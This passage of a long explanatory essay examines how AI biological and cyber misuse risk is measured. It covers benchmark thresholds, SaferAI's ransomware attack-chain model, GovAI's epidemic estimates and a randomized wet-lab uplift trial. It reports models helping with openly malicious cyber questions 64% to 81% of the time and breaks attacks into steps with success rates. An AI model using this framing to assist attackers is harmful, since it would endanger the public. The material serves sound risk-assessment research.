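Leading models now pass most of the older tests. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It also scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.22.

Such tests also saturate, meaning they stop distinguishing one model from the next. On the latest version of the image test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the older version, Opus 5 led 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic considers these differences meaningless for its known-weapons threshold.

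Once a model passes a single-skill test, the developer can no longer use that test to rule out danger, and so loses its simplest argument that the model is safe. Under the inequality, a pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. But the developer then has to argue for safety from its safeguards or from the requirements that the model still can't meet.

For known weapons, Anthropic bases its risk assessment on safeguards. It treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had crossed the threshold, though it doesn't claim to know that it has. The protections include filters that check conversations as they happen, vetting for users who want exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, Anthropic judges the catastrophic risk in this category to be low but not negligible. It says it may spend less time discussing whether a model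 has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that threshold are in place.

This makes sense, since the answer would no longer change what the company does. It also means the capability score has little to do with whether the release is safe. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so no test of that model's skill could tell them apart. Yet according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its strong safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

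OpenAI has also had to rely on more than low scores. In September 2026 it rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time, after GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model's November successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, got the same cybersecurity rating and were rated High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI released both. When a company releases models above its thresholds, the important question is how well its safeguards work.

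Anthropic still argues that its models lack something necessary for novel weapons. It lists weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Its evidence comes mostly from people, because these weaknesses are hard to capture in an automatic test. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

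This reasoning has become harder to defend. In June 2026 Anthropic called the same conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the most recent exercise, teams had 16 hours to produce research plans with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, while their estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again concluded that the model was below the threshold.

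The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that conclusion but wants to know what score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method will catch a dangerous model in advance. His request is reasonable because, without a number chosen beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether a score of 3 is far from the danger line or just below it, and the company can keep finding weaknesses in any model that isn't perfect.

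Developers can also write harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI is trying out. In one, the model has to predict whether experiments will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it has to invent new methods for computational biology. A low score on such a test tells us about a model's limits as a scientist. But copying a known pathogen doesn't require inventing a method, so a model that fails might still help someone do it. Tests of scientific originality suit the novel-weapons threshold much better.

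### Tests without criminals

Lukošiūtė and Swanda think cyber tests leave out the people who would use the skills they measure. To show what difference this makes, they wrote 100 questions of the kind an attacker might ask partway through an attack, such as how to search a Linux computer for access keys. They put the questions to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three leading models of 2024.

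When the questions concealed their purpose, the models were willing to help 90% to 99% of the time and answered 33% to 55% of the questions correctly. When short requests made the malicious purpose plain, the models still helped 64% to 81% of the time. A reader with only these figures might conclude that refusals were failing and that criminals had gained a fairly capable assistant.

The two researchers then considered whether criminals would adopt the assistant, which they thought depended on its cost, whether it could attack many victims at once, how easy it was for beginners to use, and whether it helped attackers avoid detection. They judged the damage it might do by who would use it, whether it made new kinds of attack possible, and how many new attackers it would bring in. They found that it saved some time and made learning easier, but its users still needed technical knowledge and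 could do nothing fundamentally new. They rated the risk as moderate.

They support their case with an example from an earlier field of research. A paper first posted in 2013 showed that tiny changes to an image could fool an AI image-recognition system. It has been cited more than 18,000 times, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking absence of documented cases of anyone using the mathematical version of this attack to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

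They also want tests to report costs. They cite METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which estimated that AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as skilled human labor on tasks both could do. That saving could make some unprofitable attacks worth trying, which an accuracy score wouldn't show. It would matter less to a group like Conti, which already paid its technical specialists little.

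The criticism is persuasive about what the scores mean, but it is a weaker reason not to act on them, because the moderate rating depended on how capable the models were. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that they might become more concerned if a freely downloadable model without safety training did much better on their questions. They also said that automating a ransomware attacker's work after the break-in could raise the risk considerably. Models have since completed a 32-step break-in on their own. The same framework would probably give a higher rating today, in large part because skill scores have improved.

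### Acting on a cautious proxy

Defenders of single-skill scores can accept that the scores don't measure risk and reply that a safety decision doesn't need a measure of risk. In a version of this argument that Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves present, broad testing works as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will find useful and a change in technology could suddenly make an impractical ability attractive. They answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow.

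A simple calculation shows when a rough proxy is enough. Let $q$ be the chance in a given year that a model without safeguards leads to an attack, $H$ the damage from that attack, $r$ the share of the risk that safeguards would remove, and $C$ their yearly cost. The safeguards are worth having if

$$r \times q \times H > C$$

In an invented example, safeguards cost $100 million and would halve the risk of an attack. If the attack is a pandemic that does $1 trillion in damage, the safeguards pay for themselves whenever $q$, the chance of the attack, is above 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. A developer who can't tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 5% should add them either way. If the attack would do $1 billion in damage, $q$ has to exceed 20%, and the developer needs to know a good deal about criminals before deciding. A cautious proxy is therefore a better basis for decisions about pandemics than about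 most cybercrime.

Caution also burdens people with no harmful intent. Anthropic acknowledges that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests. And if every new model passes a test, the results will always support using safeguards but won't show how strong they should be.

Developers don't always treat a pass as a warning, either. In a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but they also apply to many biology tests, where Anthropic resolves such doubts in favor of caution.

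An article on gentic.news argues that uncertain measurements make a threshold more likely to be judged "not crossed" and that intermediate warning levels would correct this. Anthropic has in effect already adopted such a level for novel weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold but still restricted the model's help with advanced biology research.

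## The view that tests should score the whole chain

People who favor whole-chain scores think that decisions about safeguards depend on how many deaths to expect from releasing a model and how many of those deaths a filter would prevent. A developer whose model scores 0.87 on a virology task still doesn't know either number. These people would therefore rather have a rough estimate of harm than a precise score for a single skill.

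### Why estimate harm

US aviation rules already require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of nonstop flying. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks, want similar figures for AI. For example, they would like to be able to say with 90% confidence that a model scoring above a certain level on a benchmark has an expected damage of more than $1 billion a year. A regulator could then limit expected damage, and a developer could show how much a safeguard reduces it.

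They also argue that separate tests can miss a model that helps only a little with each of several steps, because the gains multiply.

Another advantage of numerical estimates, according to Murray and colleagues, is that they can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply ransomware damage by ten and losses don't rise, somebody has to find the error. A claim that AI gives criminals "significant" help is much harder to refute. But this check is of little use for deliberate pandemics, because there is no record to compare the estimates with.

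Skeptics have asked for whole-chain estimates too. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues doubted that the research available in 2024 showed an immediate danger from AI. They called for analysis of the whole chain, from intention to release, because access to information is only one part of it.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks. They chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. In the simplest, an amateur with no more than $1,000 sends phishing emails to redirect a company's invoice payments. In the most advanced, a government's best hackers steal missile designs. For each scenario, they estimated the four factors that make up expected harm, including the number of attackers and the damage.

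They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' methods, and linked the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The chance of passing each step depends on a benchmark score at the top of the network and on having passed the step before. Multiplying these chances together, by the chain rule, gives the chance of completing the whole attack.

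The scores come from two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programs that pay people for reporting them. For each estimate, an expert looked at one of these tasks and imagined that a ransomware group had an AI that could do it and everything easier. The expert then judged, for instance, how often the group would get into a company's network. Nobody has data connecting an AI's ability to do these tasks with a group's success in real attacks, so the whole model depends on these judgments.

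Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their level of confidence. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which is meant to let experts learn from one another without simply following the most forceful participant.

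The process takes weeks or months, so the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defense. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each quantity from one expert's range and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, switching between experts, to produce a spread of possible totals. Using only one expert's values in each run matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one quantity may be pessimistic about the others.

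### From an attempt to a ransom

The small-company scenario is an example of how Murray and colleagues reached their numbers. They assumed that the eight main ransomware suppliers had about 700 affiliates. They judged that about 200 of these were groups of around ten people, that 40% of those groups attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

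They found little direct evidence on how often such groups attempt attacks. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean 160,000 a year for each criminal, presumably because it included every email or automatic scan. So they worked backward from records suggesting three or four successful attacks per person a year. At a 10% success rate, a group of ten would make about 350 attempts a year. An estimate from working hours gave 150, and they settled on 200.

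The table gives the chance of passing each step before AI, leaving out steps that nearly always succeed.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious programs | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Spreading to other computers | 65% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | About 30% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 11%, close to the 10% that Murray and colleagues used for technical success. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would therefore succeed roughly 200 times and collect about 60 ransoms.

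The estimate of attempts partly depends on the estimate of success, but the starting figures still stay close to what investigators have observed. If the true success rate were 5%, for example, working backward would give twice as many attempts and the same number of victims. The estimates of what AI adds can't be checked this way, because nobody has observed its contribution.

### Payment is a step, but laundering isn't

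This model includes a probability of payment and counts the damage from an attack as the ransom plus the cost of recovery. It has no probability for laundering, so in effect it assumes that laundering always works. Laundering is mentioned in the description of the group, which may leave the job to its ransomware supplier, and in a list of expenses, which includes fees of 1% to 3% for services that disguise the source of cryptocurrency.

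For a single attack this makes no difference, since a ransom costs the victim the same whether or not the criminal can spend it. It matters more over several years, because criminals will probably stop if they can't spend their money and have to stop if they are arrested. An AI that made laundering safer or arrest less likely could therefore increase both the number of groups and the number of attempts. But the model would include that effect only if an expert thought of it while estimating those two numbers.

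The model may also underestimate AI's help with getting paid. The simulated experts agreed that AI would make almost no difference, because payment depends on the victim's finances, backups and insurance. But they had to judge this from an AI's success at technical tasks, and they pointed out that skill in cryptography has little to do with negotiation. An expert who had seen an AI bargain with a reluctant company might have answered differently. None of the five specialized in negotiation or money laundering.

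### What AI changed in the cyber model

Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI at two levels of capability. The lower level was the best performance as of October 2025, when the leading models could do 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The higher level was the ability to do every task in both. Models have improved so much since then that the higher level is probably the better guide now.

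At the October 2025 level, AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts thought AI could already write personalized emails and gather information about the recipients. At the higher level, the estimates of total risk were significantly higher still.

The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by governments. It fell partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the high values that had raised the baseline average. This second cause is a flaw in the estimates and is unrelated to how AI affects crime.

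The main source of the increase varied by scenario. In some it was the number of attackers, and in others it was the chance of success or the damage. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected more attempts to attract more police attention. If these results are right, a test that covers only the chance of success will miss much of AI's contribution. But they come mostly from simulated experts, so they are better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

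Murray and colleagues also looked for signs that AI would let ransomware groups move on to larger victims, and found no clear ones. The number of groups attacking small companies grew, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. This evidence is weak because the large-company scenario was one of the two with strange estimates. The results for sabotage of power companies were mixed. AI drew more attackers to large targets than to small ones, but successful attacks on the large ones increased less.

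The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this could simply be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' for the same scenario.

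In their reasoning about the number of attackers, the simulated experts mainly disagreed about whether would-be criminals lack technical expertise or lack organization, money and contacts. Their answers diverged more as the imagined AI became more capable. Amodei disagrees with Lyne and MacColl about the same question. The model doesn't resolve it, but it does show that the answer affects estimates of the number of attackers.

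Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions push the estimates up, at least for models with good safeguards.

### A lone attacker and an epidemic

GovAI, a nonprofit research organization, has a simpler model of a much rarer event. In this model, written by Luca Righetti, a group of one to five people who aren't acting for a government or a terrorist organization releases a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

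1. The number of people with a given education and enough money for the equipment.
2. The share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory.
3. The share of those who could also manage it in the real world, where they would have to get materials, stay hidden and release the virus.
4. The share who would try in a given year, meaning that they would put in at least a month of work.
5. The chance that a release starts an epidemic.
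6. The number of deaths if it does.

GovAI estimates the first four separately for people with laboratory-based biology PhDs, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. It then imagines an AI that passes two tests. In a trial, the AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. It also helps them write attack plans that judges rate 7 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in a 2023 study.

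Arrows in the table show what changes with the AI.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also manage it in the real world | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In both cases, GovAI estimates that a release has a 20% chance (10% to 40%) of starting an epidemic and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people (100,000 to 10 million).

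The third row needs a correction. GovAI's summary table describes it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", and gives 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other two groups. That would make the most trained people the most likely to fail. The body of the report calls the same quantity a success rate, gives the values above, and explains that PhDs have more believable reasons for buying the materials. The totals confirm this, because if the summary's figures were failure rates, about 280,000 people could carry out an attack before AI, three times GovAI's own total.

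GovAI's results are below, with 90% ranges in parentheses. The reviewers were six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Reviewers' median for that chance | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
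| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers' median for deaths | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The death tolls are averages over many years, most of which would have no attack. GovAI notes that an increase of this size would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people. A virology benchmark score can't be compared directly with that definition.

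GovAI also considers an AI that helps find a dangerous new virus. It raises the chance that a release starts an epidemic to 30% and the deaths from an epidemic to 10 million, which brings the yearly figure to about 52,000.

### Recalculating the epidemic model

Anyone can check the yearly chance by multiplying down the columns of the first table. Before AI, 150,000 PhDs times 20% times 65% makes 19,500 people who could carry out an attack, and the other two groups come to 52,000 each. Multiplying each group by its share who would try, and the total by the 20% chance of an epidemic, gives

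$$\frac{19{,}500 \times 0.3 + 52{,}000 \times 0.03 + 52{,}000 \times 0.01}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.20 \approx 0.16\%$$

The same calculation with the AI gives 1.1%. Both are very close to GovAI's results, but the match is partly luck. The number of people able to attack comes out at 123,500 instead of 89,000, and deaths at about 4,000 a year instead of 2,000.

One reason for the differences is that GovAI's results are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation, while some of the inputs in its table aren't medians. Deaths from an epidemic range from 100,000 to 10 million. If the median is the same multiple of 100,000 as 10 million is of the median, it is 1 million. The 2.5 million in the table is closer to the average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upward.

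Medians also don't add up the way averages do. GovAI's median estimates for the yearly chance of an attack, whether or not it starts an epidemic, are 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for others. These add up to 0.5%, but GovAI's figure for all three groups together is 1%. Each group's chance could be far higher than its median, and this is more likely to be true of at least one of the three groups than of any single group.

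Decisions about how much to spend on prevention should use the average number of deaths, not the median. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a danger causes 1,000 deaths a year and a 10% chance that it causes 100,000. The median is 1,000, but the average is 10,900. GovAI's ranges are lopsided in the same way. If they roughly follow a lognormal distribution, the type GovAI uses for several of its inputs, the average is about four times the median. The AI would then raise average deaths from about 8,000 a year to about 58,000. GovAI calls its smaller, median figures "expected deaths", so readers could mistake them for averages.

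### How the AI adds to intent

GovAI doubles the share of science graduates and others who would try, because people may be more willing to try if they know that an AI makes success much more likely. This is plausible, but it means that nearly half of the sevenfold rise in the yearly chance depends on a judgment about motives rather than on skill. With the shares who would try held at their original values, the same calculation gives 0.68% instead of 1.1%.

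Doubling the shares without improving anyone's skill would raise the yearly chance only from 0.16% to 0.20%. Extra intent matters much more when the people who have it can act on it. GovAI found a similar pattern when it varied ability and intent for science graduates. The median was under 10,000 deaths a year if 10% of them could make a virus, under 33,000 if one in a million would try, and more than 100,000 with both changes.

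The AI also changes who the likely attackers are. In the recalculation, PhDs account for about three-quarters of expected attacks before AI and about a fifth afterward. This is the shift from strong actors to weak ones that Sandberg and Nelson described.

Oddly, an AI that gives good advice on attack plans doesn't change the third row. GovAI explains that two effects roughly cancel. People who can make a virus without AI are unusually capable, so they would probably also be good at staying hidden. Those who can do it only with AI would be less capable on average, and the AI's advice makes up for the difference. This is a reasonable guess, but it means the results don't measure how much harm comes from advice on staying hidden.

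The second row includes patience. GovAI estimates that 32% of people who put a month into such a project would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. But it adds the trial's 10 percentage points directly to the share of science graduates who could make a virus. If all the volunteers stayed for three months and only a third of real attackers would, the trial's result would add about 3 points.

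### Costs instead of probabilities

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind analyze an attack chain by the resources each step takes rather than how likely it is to succeed. According to Murray and colleagues' summary of *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), the DeepMind researchers used records of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose typical attack chains. Experts then identified the bottlenecks, meaning any step that takes at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack. Finally, the researchers measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

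The time and money an attack takes are easier to observe than probability, since a tester can time a task with and without AI. They also explain why AI might matter to people who already have every skill they need. A ransomware group that can carry out an attack for half the price can afford to target twice as many victims.

But the costs of an attack's steps add up, while their probabilities of success multiply. If a step takes 60% of the budget and AI cuts its cost by 90%, the whole attack costs 54% less. The same cut to a step that takes 10% of the budget saves only 9%. The step where most attackers fail can also be a cheap one. Moving a ransom through a cryptocurrency exchange, for example, may take only a few minutes but lead to an arrest. An analysis of costs could leave out such a step, even though an analysis of probabilities would weight it heavily.

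Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they think probabilities apply to more kinds of risk. That seems right for a lone attacker who needs to succeed only once. For crime that people commit as a business, costs may be the better guide to how much of it will occur.

### Guesses with decimal points

The main objection is that multiplying guesses gives false precision. A figure such as 1.05% a year looks like a measurement, and officials may remember it after they have forgotten the range of 0.15% to 12.75%. GovAI itself notes that experts have reached vastly different conclusions from similar models, as Matthew Bunn and John Mueller did when they calculated the risk of nuclear terrorism. It also notes that past predictions of very rare events provide little evidence of who predicts them well.

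GovAI's reviewers read a draft with its estimates before giving their own, so their agreement with GovAI is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. In a larger survey, 46 experts and 22 forecasters who had not seen the draft answered related questions. Their estimates of how many people could make a virus differed by several orders of magnitude.

Supporters of these models reply that decision makers have to guess anyway. A company that releases a model without extra safeguards has in effect judged that the expected harm is small, and writing down the numbers lets other people see why. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing specific estimates will help experts find exactly where they disagree. Readers can change the assumptions they dispute in the epidemic model, which they couldn't do with a statement that the risk is "moderate". Someone who thinks that AI won't encourage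 more people to attempt an attack can leave the shares who attempt one unchanged and get 0.68%. Someone who thinks that attackers give up easily can lower the share who could make a virus.

Finding a disagreement doesn't always help to settle it, though, especially when it concerns intent. GovAI gives the example of ricin, a plant poison. The United States has had about eight public cases this century, but some experts told GovAI that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they're right, the public record is too low by a factor of about 30. In the cyber model, no single quantity accounted for most of the uncertainty, so measuring one of them better wouldn't remove most of it.

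Both models build on single-skill scores rather than replacing them. One starts from hacking benchmark results and the other from the result of a laboratory trial, and if those are wrong, the estimate of harm will be wrong too. The models add an explicit guess about everything the tests leave out.

Whether the guess is good enough depends on the decision. GovAI values the increase in deaths at about $100 billion a year, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, safeguards costing $100 million a year would be worthwhile if they removed just over 1% of the added risk. The uncertainty hardly affects that choice, but it matters a good deal when deciding whether to keep biologists from using the model for legitimate research.

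## Whether help with one task leads to finishing the whole job

In GovAI's epidemic model, a hypothetical AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus by 10 percentage points. Researchers tested real AI models in the eight-week laboratory trial of 2025 and found no such rise, although AI seemed to help people with parts of the work.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The research group Active Site ran the trial with 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Half of the participants came from biological fields, so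 many already knew some biology even though they were new to laboratories.

Each person worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

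The five tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing human cells (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The researchers decided beforehand that their main measure would be how many people completed the middle three tasks, which they call the core sequence.

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
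|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Whole core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

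None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant, with 79.7% of those who had AI succeeding and 62.5% of those who didn't.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model because there were few successes. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that it helps at all.

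They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so one early lead can show up several times. Some of the early steps also required very little, such as starting the task or asking for materials, even the wrong ones.

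### Why more progress didn't mean more finishers

Most people who succeeded at cell culture failed at a later task. In the control group, 42 people grew the cells but only five finished the core sequence, so more people could easily succeed at cell culture without changing the number who finish.

Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had finished the core sequence. By the table's figures, AI users were 0.85 times as likely as the others to succeed at cloning and 1.54 times as likely to produce the virus. Multiplying these gives 1.3, which suggests that the AI group should have had slightly more finishers. It had one fewer, because a smaller share of its virus producers also succeeded at cloning: four of 14, compared with five of nine in the group without AI.

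Perhaps AI helped some extra people produce the virus who still couldn't manage cloning. They would resemble the newly skilled hackers in the invented country, most of whom still lacked another trait. With so few people, chance could also explain the difference. But the control group shows that abilities go together, since only 18% of the whole group succeeded at cloning, compared with 56% of those in it who produced the virus.

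### What nine finishers can show

We can't tell from nine finishers whether AI helps people finish. If one more AI user had succeeded and one more person in the control group had failed, the ratio of the AI group's finishing rate to the control group's would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. The interval is consistent with AI having cut the chance of finishing by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Even if AI doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time.

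The trial is still evidence against the very large effects that many people expected. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. Only four of the 77 participants in the AI group finished, and the 95% interval for that group's success rate reaches only about 13%, well below both figures.

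Forecasters also expected a much smaller change in real outbreaks than in laboratory success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they predicted the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. This is consistent with other requirements stopping many of the newly skilled people. The difference may also arise because forecasters counted outbreaks that start with accidents at professional laboratories.

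Even the core sequence was incomplete. Staff supplied the DNA for virus production, so someone who had failed at cloning could still attempt that task. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or use the product of one task in the next. They would therefore probably have done worse in a real project of the same length.

A real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, though. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. In a longer trial, this head start might have led more of the AI group to finish, or the control group might have caught up.

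### Wrong advice about DNA

At first, the cloning results seemed to show that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, 56 asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, changed that interpretation.

According to their notebooks, many participants requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 of the 60 used the right pieces, and four of those chose the wrong method for joining them. Of the 29 people left who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original count implied.

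Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, so an AI should be able to help with it. In the conversations, though, the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice. If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 of the AI group would have completed cloning, compared with 14 of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who avoided the mistake may also have been better at the laboratory work. Still, it makes the trial weaker evidence that a lack of practical skill will hold novices back however good the advice is.

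Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find a larger effect.

Other findings from the trial suggest that text has limits as a way of teaching laboratory work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group's confidence that AI was helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier AI users were not clearly more successful at cell culture. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped a model identify the problem.

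### The same generation of models on a computer

A second trial with models of about the same age gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covered work that people can do entirely on a computer. Its headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, so novices with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

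*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name the AI system, the people, the outcome and the comparison instead of using the phrase "human uplift study". When the two trials are described that way, they have little in common except the models and the control condition.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153, mostly undergraduates | 10 from non-technical fields and 47 with technical backgrounds and programming experience |
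| Assignment | Random, with each person in one group | The 10 alternated between AI and no AI, and the 47 stayed in one group |
| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Tasks | Five physical procedures | Eight sets of questions and design problems |
| Scoring | Whether a sample or result met a fixed standard | Mostly whether each answer was correct |
| AI | Mid-2025 models without safety filters | Mid-2025 models, some of which occasionally refused |
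| Comparison | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |

The difference in scoring helps explain the results. A person who gets a correct answer from a model can copy it out and score higher. In the laboratory, a person with correct advice still had to keep cells alive for weeks, and one mistake could mean starting again.

The largest gain in the computer-based trial came on a DNA design task, where the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. On a virology test, the average was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI.

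AI didn't help on a long virology design problem. People without it scored 0.582 on average, and people with it scored 0.534. The researchers suggest this was because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. That would fit the general rule that AI adds less when people can already get what they need elsewhere. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

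### When the model does better alone

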